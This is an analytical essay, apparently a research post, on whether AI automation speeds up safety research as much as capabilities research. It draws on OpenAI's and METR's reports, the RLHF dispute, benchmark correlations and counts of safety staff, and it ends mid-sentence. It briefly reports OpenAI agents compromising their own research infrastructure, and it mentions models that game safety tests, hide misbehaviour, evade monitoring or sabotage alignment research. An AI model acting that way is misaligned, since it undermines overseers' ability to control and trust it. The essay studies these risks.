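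The evidence is better on substitution within a researcher's own job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa considers the case where researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else. In that case, if coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. Since it rose eightfold, researchers must be able to use extra code without a matching amount of other work.

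Under Cobb-Douglas, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this factor stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily code replaces other work. In Greenblatt's formula, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research only about 1.8 times as fast overall, because it adds no compute for experiments.

The weak point is the eightfold figure, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa makes a rough correction for length, allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets a gain of about 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

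How much extra compute would speed up safety research depends on whether safety researchers lack compute, people or good ideas. If Greenblatt's exponents apply, doubling safety compute without adding staff makes safety research 37 percent faster. If safety researchers already have all the compute they can use, doubling it speeds up their work by almost nothing, and taking the compute from capabilities research would help mainly by slowing capabilities research down.

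Little public evidence shows which shortage is most serious. Anthropic has said that safety work usually needs less compute than frontier training, which suggests that chips aren't always the problem. Nate Soares's argument about serial research implies a shortage of good concepts. The main shortage probably varies within the field, because training hundreds of models with hidden faults to see whether a new test detects them takes many chips, while working out what it would mean for a superhuman system to be honest takes hardly any.

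Some safety work can use a lot of compute at short notice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company restricted reinforcement learning, the training method in which a model improves by trial and error, after its agents compromised its own research infrastructure in July. From July 20 to August 6, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments with its Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements. This was mostly emergency engineering, so it doesn't show that long-term alignment research could use as much compute.

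In August, OpenAI imposed further restrictions on Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, compute for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but compute for other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. A rule that limits one kind of capabilities research may therefore add little to safety research unless it also specifies where the freed compute should go.

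### When compute does the work of people

AI agents need chips to run. A lab that lets agents write code, start experiments and interpret results is therefore turning compute into labour, and it can add more labour within hours.

OpenAI reports that before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. This ratio is based on running time, and an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

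The company believes it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

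OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up, found that agents working without any help completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). By then, the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

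Such differences limit the overall gain, because the work that agents can't do takes up more and more of the researchers' time. OpenAI expects these tasks to become the main bottlenecks, and compute may also limit progress more as other constraints ease. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. But its compute had also grown a lot, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

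If AI systems did all the labour, compute would matter much more than it does now. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling a lab's compute raises the rate of progress by 37 percent when people do the work. If compute also provides the labour, doubling it doubles both the labour and the compute for experiments, and so doubles the rate, at least until easy discoveries become scarcer. The lab would then do best to use 55 percent of its research compute to run the AI researchers and 45 percent for their experiments.

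This could greatly change the balance between safety and capabilities even if a lab left its budget unchanged. Suppose a third of the researchers work on safety and two thirds on capabilities, while safety gets 5 percent of total compute and capabilities 50 percent. If both kinds of research follow Greenblatt's formula and are equally productive, safety research advances at 24 percent of the speed of capabilities research. If AI systems then replaced all the researchers, and each side ran them on its existing compute, that figure would fall to 10 percent.

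In this example, the safety staff had partly made up for the lack of safety compute, and automation removes that advantage. As AI does more of the work, a lab's headcount becomes a worse measure of its safety effort, and the share of its compute used for safety becomes a better one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of this acceleration so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working on it full-time between August 12 and October 29. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa adds in *Twice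 as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fit about equally well.

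When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later improvement look larger. Even so, unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change of pace rather than a single jump.

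METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the 80 percent estimate is right, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would be advancing about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

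Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to keep back confidential information that could help other developers go faster. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that it saw none that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

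METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. The conflict of interest is easy to overstate, since Anthropic's own estimate was similar.

 

Brinsa writes that in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, the company's central estimate was that AI was speeding up research by a factor of just below 2. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

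That factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

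In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers would need to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms and designs, so if training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, researchers need to work about four to nine times as fast.

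Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers now work about ten times as fast, meaning each does ten days of thinking, talking and coding in one day, which is worth more than having ten times as many colleagues. Under Greenblatt's formula, a doubling takes only a 3.5-fold gain, because the formula treats total progress as the product of labour and compute, has no separate step for algorithms, and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

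Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain on average, which Cotra notes is close to the estimate of ten. But this figure came from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find it difficult to judge such gains accurately. Kwa mentions a METR experiment in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. That experiment used early-2025 models, so it is a reason to distrust self-reports, but not to doubt that AI speeds up research now.

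The assessment estimates how much r has risen but not how much s has, and we would want both to judge the balance between safety and capabilities. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between the two, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Whether AI speeds up safety research as much

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". This is largely right, because both kinds of research involve writing code, training models, running tests and analysing results, and an agent that can do these things for one can often do them for the other. If AI helps both equally, r and s rise by the same factor and their ratio stays the same.

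A lab still has to decide how many agents work on safety. OpenAI warns that it can't assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself without people.

A more basic worry is that safety results are harder to check than capabilities results. When an agent proposes a new training recipe, researchers can train a model with it and see whether the model scores higher. They can also test whether a proposed honesty method makes a model lie less often, but the model may only have learned to recognise the test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate for this reason. AI systems' attempts to hide misbehaviour could make it difficult to tell whether safety is improving.

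In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes experimental alignment research from conceptual work, such as arguments about how a far more capable system would behave. People can check experiments much as they do in other sciences, but they have to judge conceptual work more as they judge philosophy, where experts can disagree for decades. An AI system with goals of its own might also sabotage the research meant to control it. Carlsmith still thinks automation has a real chance of working. One approach he favours is to automate experimental work first and use the results to make AI systems trustworthy enough to do the conceptual work.

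A made-up example shows how much checking could matter. Suppose AI makes everything ten times as fast except judging whether results are trustworthy, which people still do at their old speed. If judging takes up 20 percent of capabilities work and 50 percent of safety work, and researchers can't skip it, capabilities research becomes about 3.6 times as fast and safety research about 1.8 times as fast. The ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress falls by about half, even though the agents are equally good at both jobs.

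One reply is that capabilities researchers have trouble checking their results too, since a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a more useful model, and METR's estimate for Anthropic applies only to well-specified tasks. OpenAI's figures also suggest that being easy to check isn't enough, because people can test inference code fairly directly and agents still fail at most of the complex tasks. AI may also make checking faster. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave detailed logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that AI could speed up the development of automated oversight tools. Researchers who no longer write code by hand could spend the time they save on oversight, although they could equally spend it on capabilities.

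I think the worry is stronger for conceptual work than for experiments.

If AI mainly speeds up experiments, safety research as a whole gains less the more it depends on new concepts, which Soares regards as the bottleneck.

If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, a lab can compensate by giving safety more resources. Suppose AI makes capabilities research 2 times as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast. To restore the old ratio, the lab has to speed up safety research by a further factor of 2/1.5, or 4/3. With linear returns (an elasticity of 1), that takes a third more safety input. With an elasticity of 1/2, it takes (4/3)² times as much, or about 78 percent more.

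The table gives the share of compute that safety would need in a lab that starts at 5 percent, if the extra compute comes from customers.

| Speedup of capabilities research | Speedup of safety research | Safety share needed, elasticity 1 | Safety share needed, elasticity 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 5% | 5% |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| 2 times | 1 time (no change) | 10% | 20% |
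| 10 times | 4 times | 12.5% | 31% |

If the lab takes the compute from capabilities research instead, it needs to move a little less, because the move also slows capabilities. In the case with multipliers of 2 and 1.5 and an elasticity of 1/2, a safety share of about 8.3 percent is enough.

A company could therefore close a small gap with more compute, but a large one could require more than it is likely to give up. More compute also may not help if too few people can judge the results. In that case, the company would have to train or hire more of them, find faster ways of checking, or slow its capabilities research.

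Nobody can fill in the table for a real company yet. Chan and colleagues write that it is unclear whether AI raises safety teams' productivity as much as other teams', and they recommend that companies track the difference. The easiest ways to do this are to test AI systems on both safety and other research tasks, and to survey both groups of staff. A randomised trial, in which some researchers work with AI and others without, would take more effort but give better evidence. OpenAI already reports separate success rates for monitoring training runs and for writing inference code, so it could presumably report them for safety research too.

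## When work on one side advances the other

Some research advances both safety and capabilities, although the examples so far have counted every hour of work as one or the other. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, and also gives the company a better product to sell. Economists call such a side effect a spillover. Spillovers make the ratio of safety progress to capability progress harder to raise and to measure. They have also led to a long dispute over whether some of the best-known safety research has made the world safer.

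### A ceiling on the ratio

Let Es and Ec be the effort that goes into safety and capabilities. Suppose that a fraction σ of safety effort also advances capabilities, and that a unit of effort is equally productive in both. If returns don't diminish, the ratio of rates is

Es/(Ec + σEs).

Take a lab that devotes 5 units of effort to safety and 50 to capabilities, and then moves 20 units from capabilities to safety.

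| Safety effort | Capabilities effort | Ratio if σ = 0 | Ratio if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 25 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The spillover hardly matters at the original split, because half of 5 is little compared with 50. After the move, it lowers the ratio by 29 percent and weakens the slowdown, so capability progress falls by 19 percent instead of 40.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by Es gives 1/(Ec/Es + σ), which cannot exceed 1/σ. If half of safety work also advances capabilities, safety can progress at most twice as fast as capabilities, even if the lab closes its capabilities teams.

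Spillovers also make the split ambiguous. In the second row, with σ at 0.5, 12.5 units of effort serve both purposes. If the lab counts them as safety, it reports a ratio of 0.83. If it counts them as capabilities, it reports 0.29. The true ratio of progress is 0.59. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that audits use the stricter rule and count compute with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities. Spillovers also matter for policy in Gan's model, where committing early to a fixed rule has little downside unless safety work also advances capability.

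We can also ask whether a single project with a spillover is worth doing. Suppose it adds ΔS units of safety knowledge and ΔC units of capability today. By the time the dangerous system arrives, it has changed the total safety knowledge by

ΔS − ΔC × (s + q)/r.

The second term is the safety lost because of the spillover. The system arrives ΔC/r months sooner, and each of those months would have added s units of safety from research and q from the passing of time. With r = 10, s = 2 and q = 1, a project that adds one unit of capability has to add 0.3 units of safety to make up for that loss.

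That standard is easy to meet, and easiest when safety research is slow, because losing a month then delays little safety progress. It is too lenient if the project uses up time needed for the serial research that Soares describes.

### The dispute over human feedback

The usual example of a spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the original model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Safety researchers wanted such a method because people can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't specify in advance. But the training also helps turn a model that merely continues text into an assistant that people will pay for. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after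 its launch in late 2022.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and he defended the research in early 2023. He argued mainly that a field has to build basic solutions before it can work productively on harder problems. RLHF is likely to fail when people can't tell whether an answer is good, or when a model behaves well only until it has the power to do otherwise. Most researchers weren't interested in these failures while they thought training on human judgements was impractical. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, also share many parts with RLHF.

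The objection is that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models and so sped up the whole industry. In the online discussion of Christiano's defence, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. The critic also worried that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which would make AI harder to regulate.

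Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. ChatGPT surprised people because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and they would have found out soon anyway. Other developers would also have adopted RLHF once it was worth money to them. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

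Christiano thought that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic thought 8 to 16 weeks. Their estimates were closer than one might expect.

The evidence on how much RLHF contributed is mixed. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman recalls that developers had access to the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before OpenAI released the chat product, which suggests that the free and simple interface mattered a lot. The critic pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was notorious in early 2023 for its hostile replies and which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. The claim about Bing's training was an outsider's guess, though, and another participant thought Microsoft had simply done the alternative training badly.

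To make their case, the critics would have to show that RLHF did something commercially important that other methods couldn't, and that nobody else would have developed it soon. They would also have to show that the lost time was worth more than the safety knowledge gained. By the formula above, if RLHF lost the field 16 weeks, it had to produce at least as much safety knowledge as the whole field would otherwise have produced in that time. Christiano thinks losing those weeks did little harm, because few people were working on safety at the time and most of the effective work will happen when dangerous systems are close. This reply is weaker if RLHF did lasting damage by making the race more crowded, because the most valuable weeks, just before dangerous systems arrive, could then be lost as well.

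Christiano's side would have to show that safety research gained from having RLHF early. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) offers some support for this. It argues that RLHF was safety research because the company could not have developed later techniques such as Constitutional AI, which relies less on human feedback, without it. But that doesn't show that the field needed RLHF as early as 2017. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work didn't succeed with models the size of GPT-3, and that it needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He regards this as the best argument against the value of the early work, because researchers could have waited and spent the time on something else.

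The known harm from RLHF therefore appears to be that it sped up capabilities by weeks or a few months. Its benefit is real, but nobody has measured it. Christiano doesn't treat every improvement to RLHF as progress in alignment, and thinks each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

### Testing for relative improvement

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed deciding such cases by measurement. They said researchers who claim to have improved safety should report how much their method raises both a safety metric and general capability, measured for example by accuracy on a standard set of images. The method passes if it improves the balance between the two. More cautious researchers should look for methods that leave general capability almost unchanged.

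One example is anomaly detection, getting a model to notice inputs unlike anything in its training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at this, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by training a more accurate model. But some methods improve detection well beyond what a model's accuracy would predict, and these pass the test.

RLHF is less effective at improving safety without also improving capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on users' preferences for how it does tasks can amount to making it smarter. They suggest teaching models about more basic human values instead. Similarly, they divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty, and recommend that safety researchers leave accuracy to others.

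Christiano disagrees with the cautious version. He would rather have ten units of safety progress with one unit of capability progress than one unit of safety progress with none. The formula for a single project gives the same answer unless one unit of capability progress cancels out more than nine units of safety progress, which would require safety to be progressing more than nine times as fast as capabilities. The ratio of safety to capability progress is a misleading measure because it is infinite for any safety project with no spillover, however small the project. He also argues that unreliability keeps companies from using AI in many products, so almost any safety method that works will make AI more valuable.

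A defender of the strict rule replied that commercial value is different from general capability, since making a model harder to trick may help to sell it but doesn't make it better at reasoning or planning. The defender accepted that the goal is a better balance, but thought that people under commercial pressure would misjudge the trade-off if they weighed it case by case. That worry seems reasonable for a lab that profits from the spillover. The rule is less convincing for the whole field, which could end up avoiding the most useful safety work because it is useful.

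### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

The test needs a safety metric, and many of the available ones turned out to be poor. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined such metrics for language models. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety gains. Hendrycks was a coauthor, and the work came largely from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

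They collected the scores of a few dozen models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge. They combined these into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. For chat models, this score captured about 71 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

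Some of the results for chat models were as follows, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts designed to get around its refusals | −0.31 |
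| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability, so a company could raise them by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. On some other benchmarks, more capable models scored worse.

Ren and colleagues judge these figures against the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, which is 0.675. This makes the safety benchmarks look slightly more like capability tests than they are, because a combined score correlates better with the benchmarks that make it up than they do with each other. If the combined score captures 71 percent of the variation, its correlation with a typical capability benchmark is about 0.84, and ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close to that. Chatbot Arena, in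 which users vote for the better of two answers, had a correlation of 0.62, so it looks less like a pure test of capability.

A benchmark with a high correlation across models can still be useful. The Brier score, which measures how good a model's stated probabilities are, had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy, but it can help researchers compare two calibration methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this, but expect that people will ignore restrictions like "only compare on the same model" once a benchmark is popular. They prefer metrics that separate safety from capabilities by design, such as a measure of calibration error alone, which had a correlation of 0.20.

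They recommended that researchers report how strongly each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. They also concluded that if a problem shrinks as models become more capable, safety researchers should usually work on something else. This is good advice only if the problem shrinks quickly enough. A model can be far more truthful than its predecessor and still not truthful enough for the work people give it.

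Later research suggests that these correlations are less stable than they look in a table. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The score's correlation with capability depended on how they calculated the score. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16, down from 0.85 for the first nine models they tested.

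They also found that a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets 0.69 on R-Judge's official score, higher than five of the 21 real models. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and a benchmark of compliance with harmful requests disappeared when they increased the number of models from seven to 18. The correlations in *Safetywashing* come from more than 18 models, but those models date from 2024 or earlier, so researchers should measure the correlations again before relying on them.

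Even a perfect measure of behaviour would not settle what "safer" means for a stronger model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with tasks that GPT-2 can't, such as weapon design. A company that reports rising safety scores may therefore be releasing more dangerous systems.

### How capabilities research helps safety

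Capabilities work can also advance safety. Altman argued in the same 2023 interview that capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing", and that progress in capabilities had allowed OpenAI to make its systems safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that training on large amounts of general data makes models more robust as well as more accurate, and that an agent that plans further ahead may be more careful to avoid actions it can't undo. Stronger models are also better research assistants and closer to the systems that safety researchers ultimately want to understand.

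Suppose that a fraction τ of capabilities effort also advances safety. The ratio of rates becomes

(Es + τEc)/(Ec + σEs).

With a safety effort of 5, a capabilities effort of 50, σ at zero and τ at 0.1, the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress is 0.2, twice what it would be without the spillover. Because capabilities research is much larger, even a small spillover from it can contribute as much to safety as all the dedicated safety work.

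But this is not a reason to do more capabilities research. If the lab doubles its capabilities effort to 100, safety progresses faster, yet the ratio falls to 0.15. The spillover keeps the ratio from falling below τ, but extra capabilities work always lowers it as long as στ is below 1, which is true whenever σ and τ are both fractions of effort.

Christiano makes a similar point without the formula. He cares about how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability. He argues that if a smart system will understand that people don't want it to harm them, it will understand this whether it arrives early or late, and that weaker systems weren't going to kill everyone anyway. He agrees that smarter systems make fewer mistakes, such as crashing a car or misreading a military crisis, but thinks such mistakes are a small part of the danger.

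### Whether safety research needs frontier models

AI companies have a more specific argument for building the strongest models themselves. Anthropic gives four reasons. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. To learn how safety methods will work on future models, researchers have to see how the methods change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on them can provide convincing evidence of it. *The Checklist*, an essay by a safety researcher at Anthropic, says that the company's safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology".

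Some safety research does depend on advances in capabilities. Studying how AI agents evade monitoring, for example, required a model that could use a computer. Anthropic also admits that research motivated by safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

But the argument applies equally well to every future model. There will always be a stronger system with problems that the current one doesn't have, so a lab could use it to justify any amount of capabilities work. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can study plenty of neglected safety problems in existing models, while capabilities research is not neglected at all. Safety researchers can let others advance capabilities and then study the results. Hendrycks and Mazeika also doubt that a well-meaning lab could keep a large lead over the rest of the field.

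Christiano defends safety work that has spillovers into capabilities, but he is much less sympathetic to scaling up models to study them sooner. He thinks the spillover is larger when the aim is to make models more capable, and that most of the easy discoveries a new model allows can still be made later. He found the counterarguments from OpenAI and Anthropic unpersuasive.

The four reasons support access to frontier models more strongly than they support advancing the frontier. A lab can study a model without selling it, and outside researchers can study one they didn't train. Anthropic, for example, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, then began deploying Claude once the gap to other public models had narrowed.

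If researchers learn most from the strongest model they have, they also have a reason to study it longer before training the next one. Bostrom's plan to get the final system early and then pause depends on this. A lab that relies on the frontier argument should be able to name the safety questions it can answer only by studying its next model, and say how long it will work on them before moving on.

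## How many people work on safety and on capabilities

Nobody keeps official statistics on how many people do AI safety or AI capabilities research. The available counts come from volunteers, journalists and research organisations, who have to decide who counts as a safety researcher and what to compare that number with. These two choices affect the ratio more than any uncertainty about the facts does.

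### Counting safety organisations

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is one of the most detailed public counts of people working on AI safety. It lists organisations in the field and estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each one has, counting two half-time employees as one. For 2025, McAleese estimated about 600 FTEs in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from his 2022 estimates of about 300 and 100.

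The technical list contains 70 organisations, of which 67 were still active in 2025, with 604 FTEs between them. The largest entry is the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40. Most of the others are nonprofits, start-ups or university groups with ten people or fewer.

McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool. He looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess of its FTEs. Readers found errors in both directions. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it had about 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese had estimated 10. He listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 non-technical FTEs, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was about the risks of advanced AI.

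The omissions probably matter more than these errors. The method misses people who work on safety at organisations that aren't known for it, such as a university researcher who spends half the week on alignment methods and the rest on ordinary benchmarks. One reader pointed out that many Chinese groups were also missing.

Another reader noticed that McAleese had raised his estimates for earlier years, for example from fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016 to more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese tends to discover groups years after they start work, the true current number is probably 50 to 100 percent higher than his estimate, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese agreed that adding more organisations had raised the estimates, but he had also changed an assumption. He now assumes that every organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded,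 so his count includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010.

This assumption also affects the growth rates. McAleese's fitted curves show the number of technical organisations growing by 24 percent a year and their FTEs by 21 percent. The true FTE growth rate is probably higher, because the model keeps each organisation's size fixed and so leaves out hiring by existing organisations.

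He gives a growth rate of about 30 percent a year for non-technical work, but an increase from 100 to 500 FTEs in three years would be 71 percent a year. If 30 percent is right, there were already about 230 non-technical FTEs in 2022, and the earlier count of 100 included fewer than half of them.

McAleese compares the 1,100 people working on AI safety with the number of researchers on other technical projects, using rough figures from ChatGPT: about 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and about 3,000 for the Human Genome Project. He concludes that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. That is true, but unlike the genome, AI is becoming more dangerous while people work on it. To judge whether 1,100 people are enough, we also need to know how many people work on capabilities.

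### Safety staff at the leading labs

Nobody has made a comparable list of capabilities researchers, so people usually use the labs' total headcount instead. In March 2026, Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* gave what she called a rough estimate of the companies' staffing. According to a summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent of their combined workforce of more than 11,000.

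The average covers companies with very different numbers of safety staff. Mentat gives about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

McAleese's figures for the same labs, from about six months earlier, are far lower, at 15 technical safety FTEs at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, a total of 85. Olson's figure for OpenAI is 13 times as high as McAleese's, and hiring can't plausibly explain that gap. McAleese counted only teams that work full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and he estimated their size partly from what they published. He accepts that he may have underestimated the labs, and a reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people.

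Mentat notes that Olson's count doesn't define "safety role". A company could reasonably use the term for alignment research, testing models by attacking them, removing abusive users or writing policy. Axios' *Help wanted* (July 2026) reported that the labs were looking to strengthen their safety teams, and one of its examples was an OpenAI post for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. That researcher may well prevent a catastrophe, but would do so by keeping people from misusing a model rather than by making the model pursue the right goals. The post probably belongs in a count of safety researchers, but not in a count of alignment researchers.

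Some people are hard to classify under any definition, such as researchers who work on human feedback, or engineers who never think about safety but maintain the cluster where safety teams run their experiments.

Counting people by team doesn't help much to show how many work on safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The next month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). An outsider's count of safety team members could fall sharply after such a reorganisation even if everyone kept doing the same work. The count could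 also stay the same while the members spent more of their time on products.

### What to divide by

A lab's total headcount includes salespeople, lawyers and accountants, who don't directly advance capabilities. Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analysed the labs' open positions in early March 2026, about two weeks before Olson's column. Sales and related roles made up 31 percent of the openings at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Research made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

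Job openings are an imperfect guide to current staff. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none, and that a team with many openings may not exist yet. Because sales hiring has only recently grown so much, researchers probably make up a larger share of current staff than of openings, but most employees of these companies are clearly not researchers.

Total headcounts aren't quite comparable between labs either. Google's sales organisation distributes the Gemini models, so its salespeople don't appear among Google DeepMind's staff. xAI was advertising 27 jobs for people who produce or label training data, work that other labs tend to outsource. A research group of the same size would therefore make up a different share of the staff at each company.

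The table shows how much the result can change with the number of research staff if the numbers of safety workers stay as McAleese and Olson reported them. The research staff figures are assumptions because the labs don't report them.

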